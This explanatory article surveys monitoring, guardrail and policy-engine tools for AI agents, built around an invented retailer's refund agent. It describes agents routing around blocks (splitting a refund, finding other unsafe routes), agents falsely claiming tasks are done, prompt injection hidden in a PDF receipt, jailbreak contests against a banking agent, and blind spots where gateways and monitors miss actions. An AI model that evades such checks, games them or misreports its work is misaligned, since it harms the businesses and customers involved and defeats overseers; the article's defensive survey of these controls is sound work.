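# Monitoring and guardrail tools for AI agents, and how organisations approve high-stakes uses

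## What monitoring and guardrail tools for AI agents do

Monitoring and guardrail tools for AI agents are programs that limit, record or stop what an agent does. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as fixing a bug in a company's code or settling a customer's complaint. A guardrail is a check that can block or change an agent's input, output or action before it takes effect. A monitor watches the agent's actions and raises alerts, and some monitors can also stop those actions. Companies sell both, often in one product, and some firms and researchers publish theirs as open-source code.

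Organisations use these tools because they want agents to work in systems that hold money or personal data, or that run live software. The tools matter most in high-stakes uses, where a wrong action could cause serious or irreversible harm. Organisations also need a process for deciding whether to allow these uses.

### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in another program, the harness, which runs a loop. The harness gives the model its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, a request for another program to do something, such as read a file or issue a refund. The harness passes on the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. Long tasks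 can involve dozens or even hundreds of tool calls in a row, according to *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a framework for checking agents as they run.

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only once somebody believes it or acts on it, but an agent's tool call can do harm directly. It can retrieve private data, change records in another system, send messages, run code or trigger something irreversible, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record what agents do. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has gathered and the changes it has made in the outside world. An operator can discard the information by restarting the agent, but the changes remain, and the operator can reverse only some of them.

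Some evidence suggests that the danger lies in tool execution. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports a security vendor's study in which tool execution alone explained 76 percent of an agent's "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a failure can spread. It was a better predictor than any single defence or vendor reputation. The percentage depends on the study's scoring method, so the ranking is probably more useful than the exact figure.

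### A refund agent

In this example, an invented retailer with invented figures uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent issues 200 refunds a day, or 50,000 over a year of 250 working days. Each refund takes about 20 tool calls, which makes 4,000 calls a day and a million a year. A tenth of the refunds, 20 a day, exceed $100. Most of the calls only read the order, the payment, the delivery record or the returns policy. The calls that change something issue the refund, add a note to the customer's account and send a confirmation email.

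Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software company meshIQ, described nearly the same case in the Help Net Security interview *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. In his version, refunds below $100 go through automatically and larger ones need a person's confirmation. If that rule exists only in the prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave, it is only an instruction, and an agent can change course as it works. Software that checks a proposed refund before it goes through can hold it regardless of what the model has written. Basu concedes that some harnesses have no reliable place to put such software.

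### Where a control can act

A control can act on what enters the agent's loop, on the action the model proposes, in the system that receives the action, or on the record afterwards. A refund goes through all four. Suppose a customer writes that a $140 coat arrived torn and asks for the money back.

A filter can check the customer's message for sensitive data or prompt injection before the message reaches the model. Prompt injection is text written to make the model follow the writer's instructions instead of the company's. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also counts tool results and stored memory as inputs, and for an agent these may be more dangerous than the message. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a PDF receipt that the agent opens halfway through the task, and a filter that checks only the opening message would miss it.

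After reading the order and the delivery record, the model proposes a call to refund $140 to the card used for payment. No money has moved yet. A guardrail at this point receives the name of the tool and its arguments (here the order number, the amount and the destination), and in some designs the rest of the agent's context as well. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test suite for agents' failures, includes three small rule-based guardrails that check proposed calls. Each can pass a call, block it, or return feedback on what the agent should correct. If the agent still fails after several tries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends the whole history to a person. A company that wants an employee to approve refunds above $100 before they take effect would pause the coat refund here.

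Wang and colleagues point out that a legitimate tool becomes unsafe when its arguments come from an untrustworthy source, so the origin of an argument matters as much as its value. For example, a $140 refund to the card number in the payment record is routine, but the same refund to a card number from the customer's email looks like fraud. A check on the amount alone would allow both.

Next the payment system receives the call and checks whether the credentials are valid, whether someone has already refunded the order, and whether the amount exceeds the price. Most of these checks are older than AI agents, and their great advantage is that they apply however the request arrived. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, point out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. A gateway between the harness and its tools receives each request in full detail, but it misses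 any program the agent's code starts on the same machine and any network connection the code opens directly. Monitoring inside the operating system detects nearly all of this activity, but not its content. The payment system can confirm that the agent has permission to refund $140, but it cannot check whether the coat was torn.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, tool calls and results, and it remains after the agent has finished. A monitor can search it within seconds or a month later, and might raise an alert because this is the third report of a torn coat from one address. How much an investigator can learn depends on what the trace records. Wang and colleagues observe that a plain log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the email's recipient came from that page or from the user. With such a log, the retailer couldn't tell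 whether the PDF had influenced the refund.

### Preventing, detecting and undoing

Sellers use "protect" loosely. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose contributors work mainly for security vendors and testing laboratories, defines prevention and detection more strictly. A product prevents a harmful outcome if it stops or seriously disrupts it, for instance by blocking a tool call, removing sensitive data, requiring a user's approval or ending the session. It detects an event if it identifies the event and records or reports it. Under these definitions, an alert sent after the data have left the company counts as detection, not prevention.

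The draft also distinguishes a third outcome, in which the model itself refuses the harmful request and the product gets no credit. An attack that fails in a sales demonstration may have been stopped by the model rather than the product, so AMTSO normally treats a test case as valid only if the attack succeeds with the product switched off. The draft covers only attacks, but its distinctions also apply to honest mistakes. If an agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly refunds a coat, for example, a tool can either prevent the refund or only detect it.

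Reversibility is harder to define. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, observe that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can reverse a mistake. They propose five classes of reversibility and apply them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In their own check of these ratings, one AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, of which 75 matched theirs. This suggests that people may often disagree about what counts as reversible.

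Cancelling a command does not always reverse its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a cancelled tool call, which does not remove data that someone has already copied, and argues for describing undo in terms of consequences. It sorts actions into four groups: those an organisation can reverse, those it can compensate for, those it can pause, and those that are irreversible. The retailer's three changes fall into different groups. An employee can delete the note on the account. The company can perhaps cancel the refund while the payment is pending, but after that it must ask for the money back or charge the card again, and the customer may object. Nobody can unsend the email, but the company can send a correction.

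Some software automates part of the work of undoing an agent's actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking compensating actions for anything that has already taken effect. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and, when something fails, looks up and runs a compensating action for each call. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having changed nothing outside the agent. This default is dangerous because the lack of a compensating action may also mean that the change cannot be remedied.

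### From chatbot filters to checks on actions

The first widely used guardrails dealt with conversation. In October 2023 Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues published *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), a toolkit from Nvidia that sits between the user and the model and can check both the user's message and the model's answer. In their test, a GPT-3.5 model with both checks blocked close to 99 percent of harmful prompts, up from 93 percent without them, but it also blocked 2 percent of harmless ones. Two months later Inan, Upasani and colleagues released *Llama Guard* (2023), a Meta model that labels a prompt or response "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of violation, such as violence or criminal planning. *AgentTrust* (2026) explains why these categories, though sensible for a chatbot, fit agents badly. Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, not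 on the fact that the erasure is irreversible. By April 2025 Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, also at Meta, were arguing in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that chatbot guardrails did not fully address agents' risks. Their framework added a model that audits the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed, and a scanner for insecure code. NeMo Guardrails now supports checks on tool calls as well. According to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), platforms that find the agents in a company, record their tool calls and intervene when one behaves oddly had become a commercial category by September 2026.

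Checking actions slows an agent down, because a filter that consults a model must wait for it at every decision. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives this delay as the reason such filters stay with conversational turns. The system in *AgentDoG 1.5* runs its check once, just before the agent replies, for much the same reason. That would be too late for the refund agent, which sends the money before it replies. The delay also depends heavily on the size of the model. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured 92.4 milliseconds per check for the larger version of their small injection detector, running on a data-centre processor. Twenty such checks would add less than two seconds to a refund, which a customer would be unlikely to notice. A large model that rereads the whole trace at each step would take much longer.

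### Six kinds of product

The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026 and sorted them into six categories.

| Kind of product | Tools | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails) | 17 | Text on its way into or out of the model; in some products also tool calls and their results | Block the text or call, or remove sensitive parts |
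| Tool gateways and scanners | 17 | A gateway receives the agent's requests to tools; a scanner receives the tools' descriptions or code | A gateway passes or refuses requests; a scanner reports tools that contain hidden instructions or other flaws |
| Runtime platforms | 23 | Signals about which agents a company has and what they are doing | Find unknown agents, raise alerts, enforce policy |
| Testing tools (red teaming and evaluation) | 16 | A model or agent to attack | Report weaknesses before an attacker finds them |
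| Identity and authorisation | 16 | An agent's request for access | Give the agent its own limited credentials, or refuse them |
| Audit and observability | 13 | The trace | Store, search and display it for debugging and audit |

For the retailer, an identity system would give the agent a credential that covers refunds and nothing else in the payment system. A testing tool would send the agent fake complaints with instructions hidden in the receipts, preferably before launch. A gateway would sit between the harness and the payment system. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines an open-source gateway that routes traffic between agents, models, tools and other services. Many gateways contain a policy engine, software that allows or refuses each call according to written rules. Some other products rely on a supervising agent, an AI system that oversees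 other agents. Observability products come last in the chain. One of them, Arize AX, listed in Whiting's *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), tracks an agent's steps, its tool calls, and where delays or errors occur. That would help the retailer find out afterwards why a refund went wrong.

These categories overlap. The index lists Lasso Security as a filter, but its entry also covers red teaming, agent governance and finding a company's AI systems. Toyoda and colleagues instead divide the field by mechanism, into monitoring, gateways, guardrails and access control, and many of the products the index calls runtime platforms would fall under more than one of these headings. It is more useful for a buyer to know where a product sits in the system and what data reaches it than which category it belongs to.

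The index describes itself as independent and vendor-neutral. Its front page says that every listing has been checked against the vendor's own site and that no vendor wrote its own ranking. That check establishes that a product exists and that its maker claims certain features for it, but not that the features work. The entries for the filters are all marked "Lab: pending". Buyers also have fewer live options than the 102 listings suggest, because the total includes LLM Guard, whose maintainers archived it in July 2026, and Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024. The index records both facts, which is a sign that it is kept up to date.

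### What the tools leave open

A retailer that bought one product of each kind would still have to decide whether its agent may send the $140 refund without asking anyone. The gateway can enforce a limit of $100 or $1,000, but someone has to choose the limit and justify it. One justification is that the agent's fixed permissions are so narrow that the company could tolerate the worst refund they allow. Another is that other software checks each action and catches enough of the bad ones. A company that trusts neither might require human approval for every consequential refund, or start there and give the agent more authority as its record of safe refunds grows. All four approaches can use the same products, but they differ on what should justify giving an agent the authority to act.

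## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

One view is that safety comes from limiting what the agent is technically able to do, so that the retailer does not have to trust the model at all. On this view, an instruction in a prompt is not a control. If the agent's credential for the payment system does not allow payouts above $100, the retailer does not have to predict how the model will react to a cleverly worded email.

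Brooker (2026), an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services (AWS), accepts in *Agent Safety is a Box* that careful prompting makes agents cheaper and more successful, but he thinks it is not enough for safety. Companies want agents because they can try something else when they meet a case nobody planned for, where a conventional program would get stuck. A developer who wants firm guarantees about what the model will try next must therefore remove some of this useful flexibility. Brooker would instead leave the model's reasoning unrestricted and put a "box" around it, a layer of software that fixes which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. The layer is deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer.

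*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) draws on control engineering, where engineers make an unstable machine safe by constraining its effects, without assuming that its controller is right. It proposes that the model suggest an action and give its reasons, while a separate system checks the proposal and has the authority to carry it out. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) complains that agents "have passwords but no permission slips" and treats the problem as one of authorisation, not training better models.

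Uchibeke also has some evidence from a public contest run by his company, APort Technologies, in which people try to persuade an AI banking agent to send them money. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded, and the model declined to propose a transfer in only about a quarter of attempts. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, all 879 attempts failed. However, the paper describes that level's policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of $0, and an agent that cannot pay anyone is easy to defend. (Another passage says the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients within limits.) The contest supports the narrower claim that persuading the model did not get anyone past the software. It does not show how well a policy that permits useful work would separate good payments from bad ones.

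### Narrowing what the agent can reach

Least privilege, the oldest idea here, means giving an agent only the access its task needs. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* explains that most environments for running scripts by default give a script every permission the environment has, even if the script only needs to read a log file. AWS's alternative is a scripting language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can reach the machine only through operations the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each operation against a policy.

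The refund agent doesn't need to change prices or export the customer list, so the retailer can leave out the tools for doing so. Brooker calls this the simplest form of the box, but he adds the condition that the remaining tools must not have side effects that an attacker could exploit. An email tool that accepts any recipient and any text would not meet this condition, because an agent could use it to send customer data anywhere. A safer tool would take the address from the order and fill in a fixed template.

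The agent also needs an identity of its own. If it used an employee's login, the payment system would give it all of that employee's permissions, and the log would show the employee's name beside the agent's refunds. An ordinary login also establishes only who is calling, not whether a particular call is acceptable. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport (OAP), a published specification with working software, ties an agent's identity to its permissions in a digitally signed file. The file names the agent, lists the kinds of action it may take and sets limits on them. The paper's example allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, and no more than 60 calls a minute.

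A short-lived credential limits the damage from a leak because it expires after minutes or hours. It helps even more if the agent never holds the real credential. OpenShell, open-source software for running agents, works this way. According to NVIDIA, which develops it, the agent receives a placeholder, and OpenShell substitutes the real credential only when a request goes to an approved address. A prompt injection that made the agent print its credential would reveal only the placeholder. An operator can also replace or revoke the real credential while the agent is running.

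OpenShell mainly isolates agents from the machine and from each other. Each agent runs in a sandbox, where it can reach only the files and network addresses listed in a policy file. The operating system enforces these limits and blocks attempts to gain administrator rights. OpenShell fixes the file and process limits when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules at any time. In its announcement, NVIDIA contrasts this approach with "relying on behavioral prompts" and claims that even a compromised agent cannot leak private data. That claim seems too strong, because the refund agent must be able to reach the email service and can send private data to the wrong person through that approved connection. NVIDIA's overview of OpenShell describes the design but gives no test results or figure for delay, so buyers have no evidence of how well it performs.

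A sandbox also does not enforce business rules. In an example from Uchibeke, an agent with a limit of $100 per payment tries to charge $500 over a connection that the sandbox allows, and the payment succeeds. A spending limit, however, would not stop a program from copying customer records to another machine. He therefore recommends both for any agent in live use.

A cap on the amount limits the cost of one mistake, while a cap on the rate limits how many mistakes an agent can make before somebody notices. A daily cap slightly above the refund agent's usual 200 refunds would rarely interfere with normal work, but it would stop the agent if it got stuck in a loop and kept issuing refunds.

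### Inside a policy engine

To enforce a cap, a program called a policy engine has to read the amount before the money is sent. OAP's published procedure is a good example of how one works, and it would handle the $140 refund for the torn coat as follows.

1. The model proposes the refund. Before running any tool call, the harness runs a piece of code called a hook, which intercepts the call and sends it to the engine. The harness waits for an answer.
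2. The engine reads the call's arguments and the agent's passport. It checks that the passport is valid and that it covers refunds. OAP's refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the engine refuses a call that lacks any of them.
3. The engine tests the rules. Is the amount above the limit for one payment? Does the policy support the currency, and is the reason code on the approved list? These are simple comparisons that involve no language model, so an attacker cannot argue with them.
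4. The engine allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A refusal includes a code and an explanation, which the harness can pass back to the model. If the engine is unavailable or finds no policy for the action, the answer is also a refusal. Engineers call this failing closed.
5. The engine signs a log entry that records the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the time.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, then a condition to check and an action to enforce. In their example, a transfer to anyone outside the user's family makes the agent pause and ask the user to confirm. The retailer's $100 rule looks like this in pseudocode with the same layout:

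```
rule @large_refund
trigger  issue_refund          (the agent is about to issue a refund)
check    amount > 100          (the condition)
enforce  refer_to_employee     (the action)
end
```

The coat refund meets the condition, so it waits for an employee. A $60 refund goes ahead unless another rule stops it. However, the rule doesn't check the currency, so it would let through a refund of 90 pounds, which is worth more than $100. AgentSpec's standard action for involving a person would also be a poor choice here, because it asks the agent's user to confirm, and that user is the customer who wants the money.

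OAP could not run this rule as it stands. A payment above the limit leads to a refusal, not a referral, and the setting that requires approval applies to the whole passport, not to a range of amounts. The paper specifies referral to a person, but the published software does not yet carry it out, so a company that wants it must build that step itself. (How employees then handle the refunds they receive is a separate problem.)

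These checks are fast. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, which would add about a second to a refund that takes 20 tool calls. The figure covers only the work done on the company's server, not the time a request takes to travel there and back. When he ran the engine on the same machine as the agent, the median rose to 174 milliseconds, mostly because each check started a new Python process. Wang, Poskitt and Sun report a delay of milliseconds for AgentSpec.

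AgentSpec's developers also tested it on three kinds of agent. Its rules prevented unsafe behaviour in over 90 percent of cases with agents that run code, using test prompts that covered 25 types of vulnerability. The rules also eliminated every hazardous action in a set of tasks for household robots and kept self-driving cars within the law in all the scenarios tested. These are strong results, but each benchmark consists of hazards already described, so they are weaker evidence of how well rules handle unforeseen ones. None of the tests involved payments.

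### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the agent issues twenty refunds of $90 to one customer in an afternoon. The $100 rule checks each refund separately and allows all of them, so the customer receives $1,800 without an employee seeing any of the requests. Banks call this structuring. Uchibeke concedes that OAP's first version cannot stop it. The example passport includes a daily cap, but the published procedure has no step that adds up earlier payments, though a draft of the next version includes one.

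In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a policy language built for this problem, and Brooker was one of the engineers who wrote the announcement. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains how it works. Cedar, AWS's earlier language, judges one request at a time. A Dogwood rule can also consult the history of the agent's tool calls and ask whether something has happened within a given period, how often, with how many different values, or what the amounts add up to. The software works out the answer from the history and attaches it to the new request, and Cedar then decides as before. The retailer could add a second rule, again in pseudocode:

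```
rule @refund_total
trigger  issue_refund
check    total requested for this customer in the last 24 hours,
         including this refund, > 100
enforce  refer_to_employee
end
```

The first $90 refund goes through. The second would bring the total to $180, so it goes to an employee, as do the other eighteen. The drawback is that an honest customer who returns two $60 shirts on the same day must now wait too.

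This rule counts requested refunds rather than completed ones, which matters because agents can make several calls at once. AWS describes three transfers of $2,000 arriving together under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up only completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each one arrives, whereas a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. An agent that issued all twenty refunds at once would get past a limit on completed refunds in the same way. Counting requests is safer, although a refund that failed and had to be repeated would presumably count twice.

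Rules of this kind need more computing resources, because the engine must keep a history and a decision can take longer as that history grows. They are also harder to check. AWS offers tools that analyse Cedar policies mathematically, for instance to find errors before anyone uses the policy, but these tools cannot handle Dogwood's rules about history. The published interpreter is only for experiments. Anyone who builds on it needs a record of events with trustworthy times and senders, because errors in that record can make running totals wrong.

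An agent's history also matters when the concern is where data came from. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, deals with agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. A single command can start a whole program, and its text may give little idea of what the program will do. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network request. It records how the command interacts with the operating system, infers from this what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and applies the changes only if the policy allows them.

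Tether also gives every file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which stays with the data when it is copied into another file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. A rule that checked one command at a time would treat both uploads the same way, but Tether blocks the second because the report is now labelled "sensitive".

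The same idea could help the retailer stop a refund to a card number taken from the customer's email. The number could be labelled "untrusted", and a rule could block payments to it. But Tether tracks files and network connections, not the fields of a refund request. It also doesn't keep counts or totals, which the authors leave for future work.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two public benchmarks. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs, but it also stopped 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review commands, stopped 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. Adding Tether's policy to the model's instructions lowered those rates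 to 89.2 percent and 3.5 percent. The model then stopped fewer harmless runs than Tether but still missed some harmful ones, which supports the view that enforcing a policy is different from explaining it to a model.

The perfect score came from a test that included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excluded background work and most database work. The researchers also refined their policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so false alarms may be more common on unfamiliar tasks. In a separate experiment, an AI attacker got past an early version in 40 percent of attempts, partly through file links that Tether did not follow, and only the third version stopped every attack. The paper gives no figure for the delay but reports that the tracing software slowed the experiments considerably.

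### Where rules run out

These limits work only if somebody foresees the problem and writes the rule. The running total stops twenty refunds to one customer, but not one refund to each of twenty accounts belonging to the same person. The retailer could count by card number or delivery address instead, but a determined fraudster would vary those too. AWS itself says the approach can work at scale only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. That may be true of two refund rules, but the policy in Tether's tests had 24 rules and numerous exceptions. Sistla and colleagues say that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years to develop.

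Language models can write some of the rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a tool that turns ordinary prose into Dogwood. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, 95.56 percent of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96 percent of the hazards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour, reports a worse result from another benchmark. When models translated requirements into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations kept the original meaning. A faulty rule may be worse than none if the company believes that it works, so a person who understands the policy still has to review the rules.

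An action can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a customer claims $80 by falsely saying that a coat was torn, the amount is below the limit, the order exists and "damaged item" is an approved reason, so nothing in the tool call shows that the claim is false. Uchibeke acknowledges that OAP does not protect against actions that stay within an agent's authority but have unintended effects. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28.2 percent of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1 percent in the other, because judging them requires understanding content.

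To try to fill this gap, He and Yu add a second check. Their system first tests a proposed action against the policy, then checks whether it fits the model's stated reasons and its interpretation of the situation. In their own benchmark, on a prototype for managing cloud computers, the policy blocked 93 percent of unsafe proposals and the second check caught the remaining 7 percent. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. If the result holds elsewhere, written rules would catch most unsafe actions but not all. However, the second check is weak in the refund case, because a model that accepted the customer's story would give reasons that fitted the refund.

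Another problem is that an agent keeps running after a refusal and tries something else. Brooker gives this flexibility as the reason for building the box. An agent that could not refund $140 at once might, with no bad intent, issue two refunds of $70. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a control blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

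The other 95 percent of tasks include any that the agent failed to finish, as well as any in which it caused harm. The figure also comes from a single study, and the survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty. Even so, it is a good reason not to rely only on checks of single actions. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over an agent's whole plan, instead of one step at a time, among the most important unsolved problems in the field. Running totals and labels partly address this problem, but each covers only the kinds of sequence that its author anticipated.

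Even if all of this is true, defenders of fixed limits can reply that a limit caps the loss. Brooker gives the example of a policy that allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. He argues that this lets a company calculate the most its agent could refund without worrying about the latest form of prompt injection. If a customer falsely claims that an $80 coat was torn, the retailer loses at most $80, however persuasive the claim is.

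This is the best argument for the view, and it holds up better against the objections than any claim that rules catch all bad actions. How reassuring it is depends on the limits. Brooker's two rules alone would let a compromised agent refund every order the retailer had ever taken. If the retailer also caps the agent at 200 refunds a day and sends every refund above $100 to an employee, the agent can pay out at most $20,000 a day without approval, and managers can decide whether that loss is acceptable. This limit covers only money, and only refunds that pass through the policy engine. A cap on refunds doesn't limit the harm if the agent emails one customer's address and order history to another. A rule can restrict who receives the agent's emails, but deciding whether a message reveals private information requires software that can read it.

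## Using software to judge an agent's behaviour

In automated supervision, a program examines each action an agent takes, or each finished run, and decides whether it suits the task. For example, it can read an email and judge whether the agent should send it.

One reason to use software to judge an agent's behaviour is that agents can take more actions than people can check. The refund agent makes 4,000 tool calls a day, and an employee who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 33 hours to check them all. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its article *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once.

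Human reviewers also miss many dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests as they worked. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the command shown in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, and the rate was only about 5 percent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the gap may be smaller for someone guarding their employer's money. But the gap in this experiment was very large. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers let through, while the testers refused only 6 that it missed.

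The other argument is that written rules cannot express whether an action suits its purpose, as with the $80 refund for a coat that was never torn. Tests of the second version of *AgentTrust*, a system that checks agents' actions before they run, provide some evidence for this. Extra hand-written rules raised accuracy from 48 to 56 percent on a set of test actions, but added nothing in three categories where the danger depends on intent, such as database queries that could be used for a report or for theft. Four language models from two providers scored between 83.6 and 85.2 percent. But this test set consisted mainly of cases that rules handle badly. On another set, where rules alone scored 95.4 percent, adding a model raised accuracy to only 98.3 percent.

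### Classifiers trained on past runs

The cheapest software for judging an agent's behaviour is a trained classifier, a program that learns from runs already marked as good or bad. It converts features of a new run, such as which tools the agent called and in what order, into numbers and uses them to calculate a score. The company chooses the score that triggers an alert.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested classifiers on false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but has not. The refund agent would make this error if it told a customer that the money was on its way when the payment system showed no refund. When people reviewed the same number of runs, simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge and ran 3,300 times faster. The classifiers were trained on benchmarks whose software records the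 true outcome of every task. The retailer has equally good records of which refunds went through, but not of which coats were torn.

The main difficulty is getting labelled examples. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to find the step at which a run goes wrong, so that the operator can halt the agent before the next one. The researchers had to build their own collection of normal and faulty runs because suitable data were lacking. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which a company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot see.

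Classifiers can also fail when the agent's work changes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, scored various detectors by the chance that they would rank a random hijacked run above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One design scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but none of their classifiers scored above 0.52 when trained on a different benchmark from the one used for testing. Some detectors that had outperformed their rivals did worse than them once fewer than about half the calls involved tools from the training data. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed this. If the retailer gave its agent a tool for issuing store credit, it would need to test the classifier again before relying on it.

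### A model that applies a written policy

A language model can start judging an agent's actions without labelled runs if it has a policy in plain language, a description of what the company trusts, and enough of the record to understand the proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system in unusual detail.

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project.
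2. A language model checks every other action before it runs. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before reaching a final decision.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a person.

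The policy contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending internal data outside the company. The model must also decide what the user authorised. "Clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Its verdict therefore cannot depend on how well the agent argues, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach it directly. But it also cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A refund judge built this way would not receive the delivery record it needs to tell a good refund from a bad one.

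The first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 tool calls made during work by Anthropic's employees, and the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. The complete system missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In their tests of Tether, Sistla and colleagues found that auto mode stopped 9.7 percent of harmless runs. This may be consistent with the 0.4 percent figure, because a run contains many calls. If each call has a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent calls have a nearly 8 percent chance of at least one.

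Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Products that compare actions with a purpose

Other products check more directly whether an action serves the user's goal. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model in Google's browser called the User Alignment Critic. The critic reviews each action after the agent plans it and vetoes any that does not serve the user's stated goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Chrome also asks the user to confirm purchases and other sensitive steps. Google Cloud tells corporate customers that the critic vetoes hijacked actions "instantly", which is a vendor's claim.

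Agent DLP (data loss prevention), from the security company Bedrock Data, covers agents that handle company data. According to Help Net Security's report on the November 2026 announcement, *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the product infers the business purpose behind a request and compares it with everything the agent does and with the company's policy. It can then alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action. Bedrock Data claims the product also catches actions that are harmless separately but not together. For example, if an agent collects a name, a date of birth and a medical diagnosis in separate steps, the product can mask one of them. Bedrock Data promises "minimal latency" in the announcement but gives no measurements of delay, missed cases or false alarms.

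Comparing an agent's actions with the user's purpose works best when the company shares that purpose, as it usually does when the user is an employee. The refund agent's user is a customer, and some customers want money that the retailer does not owe them. The retailer would therefore have to define the purpose itself, perhaps as "refund goods that arrived damaged", and treat the customer's message as a claim to check.

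Consultants and analysts call agents that supervise other agents "guardian agents". Gartner sorts them into monitors that observe, reviewers that check output, and protectors that adjust or block actions. Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes using all three in loan processing, from working out what a request is about to the final compliance check.

### Departures from normal behaviour

Anomaly detection checks whether an agent is behaving as it usually does. The people using it need a record of the agent's normal work and must decide how large a departure matters, but they do not have to describe each kind of harm in advance.

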